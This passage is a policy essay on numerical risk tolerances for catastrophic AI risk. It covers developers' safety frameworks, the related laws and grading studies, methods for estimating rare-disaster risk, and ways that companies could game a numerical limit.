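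Outsiders can still challenge a verbal rating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

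On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can evidently stop without a numerical limit, but describing acceptable risk with a word like "low" doesn't help outsiders predict when the company will stop or what would justify starting again.

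Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. He is right about that, but a bridge's chance of collapse also depends on how carefully people build it, and a threshold for that chance sets how careful they have to be.

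### Measuring risk against competitors

All three companies allow themselves to consider marginal risk, the risk that their own systems add. Google DeepMind added this allowance in its 2025 revision. Meta goes further and counts a model as crossing its threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, either of which would give a terrorist group enough help to build a weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses the other. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the group couldn't have built the weapon without one of them. A rule based only on marginal risk would let both companies keep offering their models.

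Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies on its marginal risk to justify continuing, it must say so publicly and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report. These rules make it harder for the company to use competitors' risk as an excuse, but they don't limit the industry's total risk.

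### From a tolerance to a test

SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the grading study, had already proposed a way to connect capability tests to a risk limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity per year. If the severity is hard to measure, a company can describe a scenario and limit its probability. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

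The company then chooses two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often people get around them. Experts map out the steps of a possible attack, estimate the probability of each, and work out how strong the safeguards must be for a given test score. If the company can't make them that strong, it stops development until it can.

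Here is an invented example. A company will accept a 1% chance per year that its model enables a cyberattack causing more than $500 million of damage. Each year, 20 criminal groups try to use the model for such an attack. Each group has a probability *q* of getting past the safeguards, and any group that does so has a probability *p* of succeeding. For small probabilities, the yearly chance of at least one successful attack is about 20 × *q* × *p*. If the model's test score suggests that *p* is 5%, the safeguards must hold *q* to 1%:

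20 × 1% × 5% = 1%

If the next model is better at hacking and *p* rises to 10%, *q* has to fall to 0.5% to stay within the company's fixed tolerance. A more capable model therefore needs better safeguards.

The same calculation also shows what risk a company accepts by releasing a model. If the company releases the second model with *q* still at 1%, it accepts a 2% chance of an attack per year, whatever is written in its framework. Campos and colleagues, like Stelling and colleagues, argue that developers without a stated tolerance set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to work out that tolerance because they would need estimates of *p* and *q*.

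Campos and colleagues also suggest treating the tolerance as a budget. A company might allocate more of it to coding ability, which could help hackers, and less to biology. In principle, they want regulators to set the total through a democratic process, with companies publishing their own until then. They acknowledge that nobody can yet link test scores to real harm very reliably.

### Twelve zeros

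Stelling and colleagues turned this method into 65 criteria and scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0%, for no mention of a practice, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Three of the criteria concerned how a company states its risk tolerance:

| Developer | Describes the harm it won't accept | Adds a probability | Gives severity and probability as numbers |
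|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere, Google DeepMind, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Meta did best on the first criterion because it listed the outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it didn't state a tolerance for losing control of an AI. Meta earned its 10% in the middle column by saying it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, and none of the 10% scores in that column reflect actual probabilities.

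All twelve also scored 0% for explaining why their tolerance differs from the norms in other industries. For seeking outside guidance on what the tolerance should be, Google DeepMind scored 10% and the other eleven scored 0%.

A company that copied the best parts of every framework would score 54% overall but only 23% on setting a risk tolerance. Developers could fix many of their other weaknesses by learning from one another, but none has written a numerical tolerance to copy.

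These grades warrant caution. SaferAI judged the companies against its own method, and it had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy. The study covers only what companies publish, so a developer with a strict private limit would still have scored zero. But the zeros depend little on the graders' judgement, since anyone can search a published framework for a probability.

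A private limit would also lack one of the main advantages of a public one, which is that outsiders can see when the company loosens it. If a company publishes a limit of 1 in a million and later changes it to 1 in 100,000, everyone can see that the limit is ten times looser. A company that only promises "acceptable" risk could loosen its standards just as much without anyone outside noticing.

### Why developers prefer to limit ability

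The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, explained the preference for capability thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It agrees that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm. Aviation regulators can use such thresholds because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. But AI developers have little history to draw on, their systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and the harm depends on how people use them.

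Compute thresholds, by contrast, are easy to check, but a small, efficient model may be dangerous while a much larger one is harmless. The Frontier Model Forum therefore sees capability thresholds as a compromise. It concedes that capability tests can miss how people will use a system after release, and it would welcome risk thresholds if methods for estimating risk became reliable.

These are good reasons not to rely on risk thresholds alone, but weaker reasons to state no tolerance at all, because choosing a tolerance doesn't require accident data.

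The Forum also says that setting risk thresholds would require difficult discussions about values among many groups. But capability thresholds involve value judgements too. A company that lets its model give a novice up to a certain amount of help with biology has already decided how much danger other people should live with, in terms that few of them could follow.

### The words in the laws

Lawmakers built on the companies' frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The main rules also share the frameworks' reluctance to name a probability:

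| Rule | What a developer must do | Harm that counts | Words in place of a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Set and justify criteria for accepting each major risk, and hold back a model that fails them | Large-scale harm, with no single figure | "acceptable" |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a framework and follow it | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | "foreseeable and material risk" |
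| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Not release a model that poses too much risk | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | "unreasonable risk" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Much the same as in California | Same as in California | Same as in California |

The European code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and may also estimate the risk itself. They must then explain to the EU's AI Office why the risk in a given tier is acceptable. Officials can object to a poor explanation, so the requirement that risk be acceptable is more binding than it would be in a purely voluntary policy. However, the code gives no figure for acceptable risk.

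SB 53 doesn't define how large a chance of 50 deaths is "material", so one lawyer might say 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million. The law requires companies to publish their own thresholds but doesn't forbid them from exceeding any particular level of risk. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

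This may encourage companies to make vague promises. If a company promised to keep the yearly risk below 1 in a million, California could ask to see the calculation and penalise the company if the risk was higher. A company that promises only to keep the risk "acceptable" gives the state much less to enforce.

New York came closest to setting a legal limit on risk itself. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Lawmakers removed the ban when they brought the act closer to California's law.

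American courts have a test for whether a risk is "unreasonable." In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if he skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. A court could apply the same test to an AI company without any fixed threshold, and the test would require more safety measures as they became cheaper. But courts usually apply it after an accident, when they can examine what went wrong, and they could not do so after human extinction. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to guess how a judge might later rule.

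Adopting the same probability limit would make these rules equally strict only if they also defined catastrophe the same way. If every company and state set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, the limit would allow about 0.005 expected deaths per year from an event that kills 51 people, just over California's cut-off. For an event that kills 2,000, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it would allow 0.2. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" mainly for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with California's definition in a separate document. For human extinction, the same limit would allow 800,000 expected deaths per year.

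### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

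Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

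A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/4 every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. One that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 and then 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4 over those two words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. He also thought it would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

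Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not measure its risk, because a model that anyone can download is more dangerous than an equally capable one with restricted access. A limit on ability also doesn't account for how many copies of a model are running, whereas each additional copy would use up part of a limit on total risk.

A limit on ability has a large practical advantage, though. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 can run the same test and agree on whether a model has exceeded the limit. They would find it harder to agree on whether the model had exceeded a limit on risk.

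They would still disagree about where to set the limit on ability, since the first person has much more reason to stop early. When a developer asked to exceed the limit, someone would also have to judge whether its safeguards were "adequate", which depends on how much risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place.

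## Can catastrophic AI risk be estimated well enough to test against a limit?

Current methods can sometimes show that an AI risk is above a given limit, but they can rarely show that it is below one. Tests alone can't confirm that a risk is below a limit like one in a billion per year. Analysts therefore combine test results with models of how a disaster would unfold and with expert judgement, and the resulting estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An error of that size matters a great deal if the estimate is close to the limit, but not if it is a thousand times over.

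### What a clean record can show

A surgeon who has performed a new operation 100 times without a death can be 95% confident only that the chance of death per operation is below about 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the simple formula behind this figure, often called the **rule of three**. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/*n*.

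To see why, suppose each trial fails with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The town's engineer used the same reasoning to get a bound of 3 in 1,000 from a thousand bridge-years without a failure.

Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours therefore requires about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years. If one of them failed, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

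Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two ways around this problem for NASA. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but they found that this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour about once in 33 million hours. But if just 1% of a version's failures come from a misunderstanding that another team shares, two versions will fail together about once in a million hours. To show that shared failures happen less than once in a billion hours, testers would again need three billion hours.

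Aviation regulators therefore require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be worse, rather than asking for a failure probability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of probabilities and firm requirements in all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and finance. They want the same for AI, but firm requirements are hard to check when nobody can read a model's internal logic as an engineer reads a blueprint.

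AI developers can collect trials much faster than aircraft manufacturers can. If a chatbot handles a billion requests a day, three days without a disaster would support a limit of one in a billion per request, but only if future requests resemble the ones in those three days. Few ordinary users are trying to build a weapon, and the harm from a plot that takes two years to carry out would not show up in three days of data.

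The record of whole years is much shorter. The public has used chatbots such as ChatGPT for four years without an AI disaster that killed a million people. Four trials are too few for the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues give for more than 30, and the exact calculation shows only that the chance was below 53% a year. Even this bound assumes that the systems of 2022 were as dangerous as those of 2026.

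The rule of three also uses only the record. If surgeons know that similar operations kill 1 patient in 1,000, a figure of 3% for the new one is needlessly alarming. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such background knowledge openly, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice where background knowledge exists, but people disagree about which past events are similar to an AI catastrophe.

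### Breaking a disaster into steps

When a disaster is too rare for engineers to estimate its probability from past cases, they can estimate the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. A *fault tree* works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an *event tree* works forwards from an initial failure to its possible consequences. A reactor's event tree might begin with a burst pipe, then branch according to whether the emergency pumps start and whether the containment building holds. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results for the paths that end in disaster. These methods are the core of probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo programme and which the nuclear industry uses to estimate the chance of core damage.

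Here is an invented chain for an AI-assisted biological attack. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and each has a range from a third of the best estimate to three times it:

| Step | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model this year | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| It gets past the safeguards | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| It makes a working pathogen | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
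| The release kills more than a million people | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| **All four happen** | **1 in 8.1 million** | **1 in 100,000** | **1 in 1,200** |

If an estimate multiplies four probabilities and each is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81. The estimate with all four too high is more than 6,500 times the estimate with all four too low, although a threefold error in one probability seems modest, especially for an event that has never happened.

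If the errors in the steps are unrelated, they partly cancel out. If each range also has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the 95% range for the whole chain is then only about 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 11,000, and the chance that the true risk exceeds the "high" result is roughly 1 in 20,000. Someone who puts a cautious bound on every step therefore gets a far more cautious total than they intended, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes for the rule of three. But the errors may well be related, because an analyst who underestimates what the model can do will probably underestimate both the second and third steps.

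Multiplying the probabilities also gives a wrong estimate if the analyst forgets that each step depends on the one before. Suppose 5% of all groups that try could make the pathogen. The groups that get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than average, so their success rate might be 25%, which would make the overall risk five times higher than the 5% figure implies. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

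Whether the estimate is good enough depends on the limit. Even the low result exceeds a limit of 1 in 10 million per year, and even the high result meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the uncertainty doesn't change the answer in either case. Between those limits, the answer depends on which column someone accepts, and many regulatory limits on individual risk lie in that range.

All of this concerns a single path to disaster. The total risk has to include every path, and other groups might attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause harm without anyone's help. A path that nobody thought of counts as zero, so the total is likely to be too low even if nobody deliberately underestimates it.

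### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method doesn't transfer directly to AI. An analyst of a power grid can list its generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing an AI system to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

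Their version starts with a systematic search for dangers. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and ask how each could lead to harm. They then trace the path from each danger to its effects on society and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Because precise probabilities would be spurious, they choose from broad bands that span orders of magnitude. A simple version of the calculation has three factors:

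P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Probability bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 3.7%, but they can't settle whether a risk is acceptable when the limit falls inside the band. If an assessor chooses the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 50,000, the result neither passes nor fails.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, the French nonprofit that graded developers' safety frameworks, use more detailed chains and connect them to test results in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For each type of attack, they estimate how many groups attempt it, how often each group tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these numbers for attackers without AI. Experts then judge how much each number would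 change if attackers had a model with a given score on, say, a hacking test. The experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Finally, a computer draws a random value from each of the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. This Monte Carlo simulation shows how often each total occurs, which gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

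The result might be a claim, with 90% confidence, that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if an AI model scores above a certain level. A regulator could compare that claim with a limit, which isn't possible with a test score alone. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If the risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded yearly damage stays the same, something in the risk model is wrong. Nobody can refute a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

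*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and compares estimates from human experts with estimates from language models. The language models' estimates could make up for a shortage of people who understand both AI and hacking. Cybercrime is a favourable case because it happens constantly and people record the losses. For biological weapons, the main evidence is that attacks have been very rare, which puts an upper limit on past risk but is little help in estimating the effect of a new AI model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm that AI has been shown to cause, so they can't yet check their risk models properly against events. They don't claim that the method works for slow, diffuse harms such as the disruption of jobs.

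### What 272 experts estimated

Another approach is to ask experts directly about catastrophe. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. One of the researchers, Michael Noetel, also reported the Australian survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as an outcome such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less measurable damage to civilisation, like the global collapse of democracy.

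The study used the **Delphi method**, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In September, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk they knew well. In October and November, they saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds. They answered for two futures, one in which governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks and one in which they take practical, cost-effective ones.

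The table gives the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks that experts rated most severe:

| Risk | No further measures (95% interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
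| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

By the experts' estimates, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without further measures. With practical measures, five still exceeded 10% and all 24 exceeded 5%. These figures can't be added to get an overall probability, because one disaster could involve several of the risks. Nobody asked the experts to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

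The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers varied far more. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 experts said they had relevant knowledge. With that many people, the width of the interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points. The average was 21%, so some experts probably answered close to zero and others above 50%. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement about severity was greatest over the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks without historical precedent, such as AI that pursues its own goals.

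The broad definition of catastrophe also makes the figures hard to compare with a limit on deaths. At $10 million a life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial cut-off of $100 billion. The researchers had planned to use a cut-off of $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks, including ordinary cybercrime, already cause more damage than that each year. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 30% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of a year with large financial losses and no deaths.

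The panel may also be too pessimistic. Its members specialise in AI risk, many volunteered, and they rated only the risks they had studied. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They cite tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI disaster that kills more than 800 million people by 2030, though much of the gap between these forecasts and the panel's estimates may come from different definitions of disaster.

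According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, most established frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 1 in 48 per year. Britain's proposed limit for an accident that kills 50 people at one site is 1 in 5,000 per year, so the panel's figure would have to be about a hundred times too high for the actual risk to meet that limit. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the risk is above ordinary industrial limits. A regulator couldn't use it to judge whether one developer's new model meets a limit of 1 in a million, because the experts rated whole categories of risk across the world.

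### Asking insurers

Unlike experts in a survey, insurers lose money if their risk estimates are wrong, so a market in AI disaster insurance would produce estimates from people with a reason to get them right. For example, an insurer that charges $10 million a year to cover a $1 billion disaster presumably thinks the yearly chance is below 1%.

Insurers have so far been reluctant to insure AI risks. EconoFact reports that they often lack reliable data on AI incidents and doubt they could cover very large losses. It cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits.

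*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the government should make insurers analyse catastrophic AI risk. Its model is the terrorism insurance programme that the United States set up after the attacks of September 2001. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers in the programme must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

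Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. They accept that such a disaster could be far larger than a terrorist attack and could set off further disasters. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of an epidemic or a power cut, whatever caused it, and that many people in 2001 considered terrorism uninsurable too. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, because insurers would give less weight to implausible scenarios.

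However, the exercise would provide only half of a risk estimate, because the Treasury asks insurers how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. A regulator would learn that a certain AI-assisted cyberattack might cost $300 billion, but would still need a probability from elsewhere before comparing the risk with a limit.

Insurance is also least informative about the worst outcomes. An insurer that covered human extinction would never have to pay a claim, so it could charge almost nothing and still make a profit. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers according to their risk, but acknowledges that governments couldn't pay after an existential disaster either. The fee for that risk would have to be based on a model or the judgment of a panel of experts, so the original problem of estimating the risk would remain.

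### Inform, not determine

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues concluded that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. One reason was the lack of past incidents. Another was that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and weaknesses in society's defences.

They still wanted companies to use such estimates when choosing capability thresholds. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model enables a deadly epidemic. Its analysts build a chain like the one above and work out the biology test score at which the risk would reach that level with the current safeguards. That score becomes the capability threshold. Staff then compare each new model's score with the threshold instead of recalculating the chance of an epidemic.

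The risk threshold should inform this choice without determining it. If the analysts have good reason to distrust their estimate, they can set the score lower or add a second layer of safeguards. Companies can also compare a risk estimate directly with the threshold before a release, but Koessler and colleagues would not let the result automatically decide whether the release goes ahead. If the estimate is high, the company might instead have to run more tests, inform its board or ask a regulator for permission.

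A company could ignore a limit that only "informs" its decision if it has merely promised to take the risk estimate into account. This is less of a concern if a high estimate gives someone outside the company the power to stop the release.

More than two years later, companies have better methods for modelling AI risk. In 2024 they had few worked examples to follow, and they can now use detailed procedures from Wisakanto and colleagues and from SaferAI. But nobody has shown that a model of catastrophic AI risk predicts well, and for the worst catastrophes, the data that could show it would come from events nobody wants to happen. Touzet and colleagues still described the modelling of AI risk as "in its infancy" in December 2025, and two months later Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable systems.

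The recommendation therefore still holds for decisions to go ahead, since an estimate below the limit may be low only because the analysts missed something. The case for letting estimates determine decisions to stop is stronger. If even the low end of a carefully made range is above the limit, better information is unlikely to bring the estimate below it, and the company should have to add safeguards before it continues. Cybercrime may be the first area where estimates deserve more weight in both kinds of decision, because analysts can compare their predictions with actual losses each year.

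### The nuclear precedent

People who want limits now can reply that nuclear engineers didn't wait for good data either. In 1967, when Britain's first nuclear power station to supply the public grid was only 11 years old, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a limit on how often reactors could release radioactive material, with larger releases permitted less often. Koessler and colleagues make the related argument that because it will be hard to agree on a limit for AI, people should start early, while there is still time to discuss it properly.

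The first full American study of reactor risk, published in 1975, also shows the uses and limits of early estimates. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Large meltdowns have occurred worldwide at about five times the estimated rate, although the study covered only two American plants.

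But the study had also found that small leaks and operator mistakes were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes caused part of the core at Three Mile Island to melt. The study had identified the right weaknesses even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Nuclear engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, and they understood the physics of a meltdown well before a large one occurred. AI developers have nothing equivalent for neural networks. People also survived the reactor accidents and could correct the estimates afterwards, which might not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

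The precedent is therefore a good reason to choose a limit early, but not to treat an early estimate as proof of safety. The NRC made this distinction when it adopted numerical goals but declined to make them a condition for a licence.

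## Would developers game a numerical limit?

Developers would probably game a numerical limit, at least when their risk estimates come out close to it. A company that needs a low estimate before it can release a product has a reason to produce one, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough to leave plenty of room to do so. German banks in a similar position understated their risks, even though regulators had approved their calculations. But a company without a limit doesn't need to lower its estimate, because it can call any level of risk acceptable.

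### Two temptations

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and a company's analysts estimate that its new model carries a risk of 1 in 8,000. Better safeguards would delay the release by six months. The analysts recheck their figures, and one finds a reasonable argument that a quarter fewer criminal groups will try to misuse the model than they had assumed. The estimate falls to about 1 in 10,700, and the model passes. Nobody has lied, and the argument may be right, but the analysts would not have looked for reasons to raise the estimate if it had first come out at 1 in 12,000.

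Koessler and colleagues count this incentive among the main arguments against risk thresholds. They warn that estimating AI risk involves so much subjective judgement that companies can get the result they want with an added "veneer of plausibility". The incentive is less direct, but still present, if a company uses the limit only to choose its capability thresholds. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which collects numerical limits from many fields, ends with the worry that regulators will ask AI companies for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

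If the company had no limit and its analysts reported a risk of 1 in 8,000, the board would discuss whether that was acceptable while thinking about the revenue it would lose in six months. It would probably approve the release, and it might well have done so at 1 in 800. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting a limit in advance prevents this.

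Under a numerical limit, developers are tempted to understate the risk instead of raising the level of risk they call acceptable. That is an improvement, because evidence can show that an estimate was wrong. If a company's analysts estimated that 15 groups a year would try to misuse the model and the police count 40, the company has to explain the difference.

The improvement depends on the company being unable to change the limit once it knows the result. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary, that the new definitions are more specific. Specific definitions are usually harder to game, so the change may be for the better. Still, a company that can redefine its thresholds between assessments is only weakly constrained by them.

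### Five ways to pass

Suppose a company's models really do carry a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills more than 50 people. The limit is 1 in 10,000, so the company should cut the risk to a fifth. It could instead use any of these methods to report a passing figure without making anyone safer:

| Method | What the company does | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
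| Optimistic inputs | Lowers each of the four probabilities in its risk model by a third | 1 in 10,125 |
| Splitting | Assesses six equally likely kinds of attack separately | 1 in 12,000 each |
| Narrower harm | Counts only attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, a sixth of the total | 1 in 12,000 |
| Shorter period | Reports the risk for two months | 1 in 12,000 |
| Marginal risk | Subtracts the 90% of the risk that a rival's model would pose anyway | 1 in 20,000 |

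A company that used all five together could report about 1 in 22 million.

Optimistic inputs are the hardest to catch. When experts think that each probability could be wrong by a factor of three, lowering it by a third looks reasonable. A company could also get a low estimate without adjusting any inputs itself. It could commission five honest analysts, who might put the risk at 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 12,000, and publish only the lowest estimate.

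Developers can get around a limit by splitting risk into categories if each category gets the full limit. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios, because those scenarios are a smaller part of the total risk. A regulator can prevent splitting by setting one limit for the total, as American space regulators did for rocket launches. Splitting is harder to detect when companies describe risks in words. Anthropic rated none of the four types of risk in its August report above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether four low risks add up to a low total.

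A limit has to exclude some harms, since otherwise a company would have to answer for every distant effect of its models. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only direct harms, such as an attack that a model helped someone carry out, and leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. But a company could choose which harms to count after seeing where its risks lie. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main risks in its August report, although he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic may well believe that argument, but a regulator with no commercial interest should decide which harms count.

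A limit on each release has the same weakness as a limit over a short period. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per model, a company that releases six models a year can impose a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,700.

Marginal risk is more difficult, because withdrawing a model makes little difference if a rival offers an equally dangerous one. But suppose that several companies take turns releasing models, and each release is allowed to add up to 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk from the models already available. If each adds 1 in 11,000, every release passes, but 20 releases together add 1 in 550. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect their rivals to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

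A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a world without these models, would stop the total risk from gradually rising. Companies could also report both absolute and marginal risk. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for doing this in its August report. A regulator could then use the absolute figure to limit the combined risk from all the companies, and the marginal figure to judge how much one company could reduce the risk by stopping.

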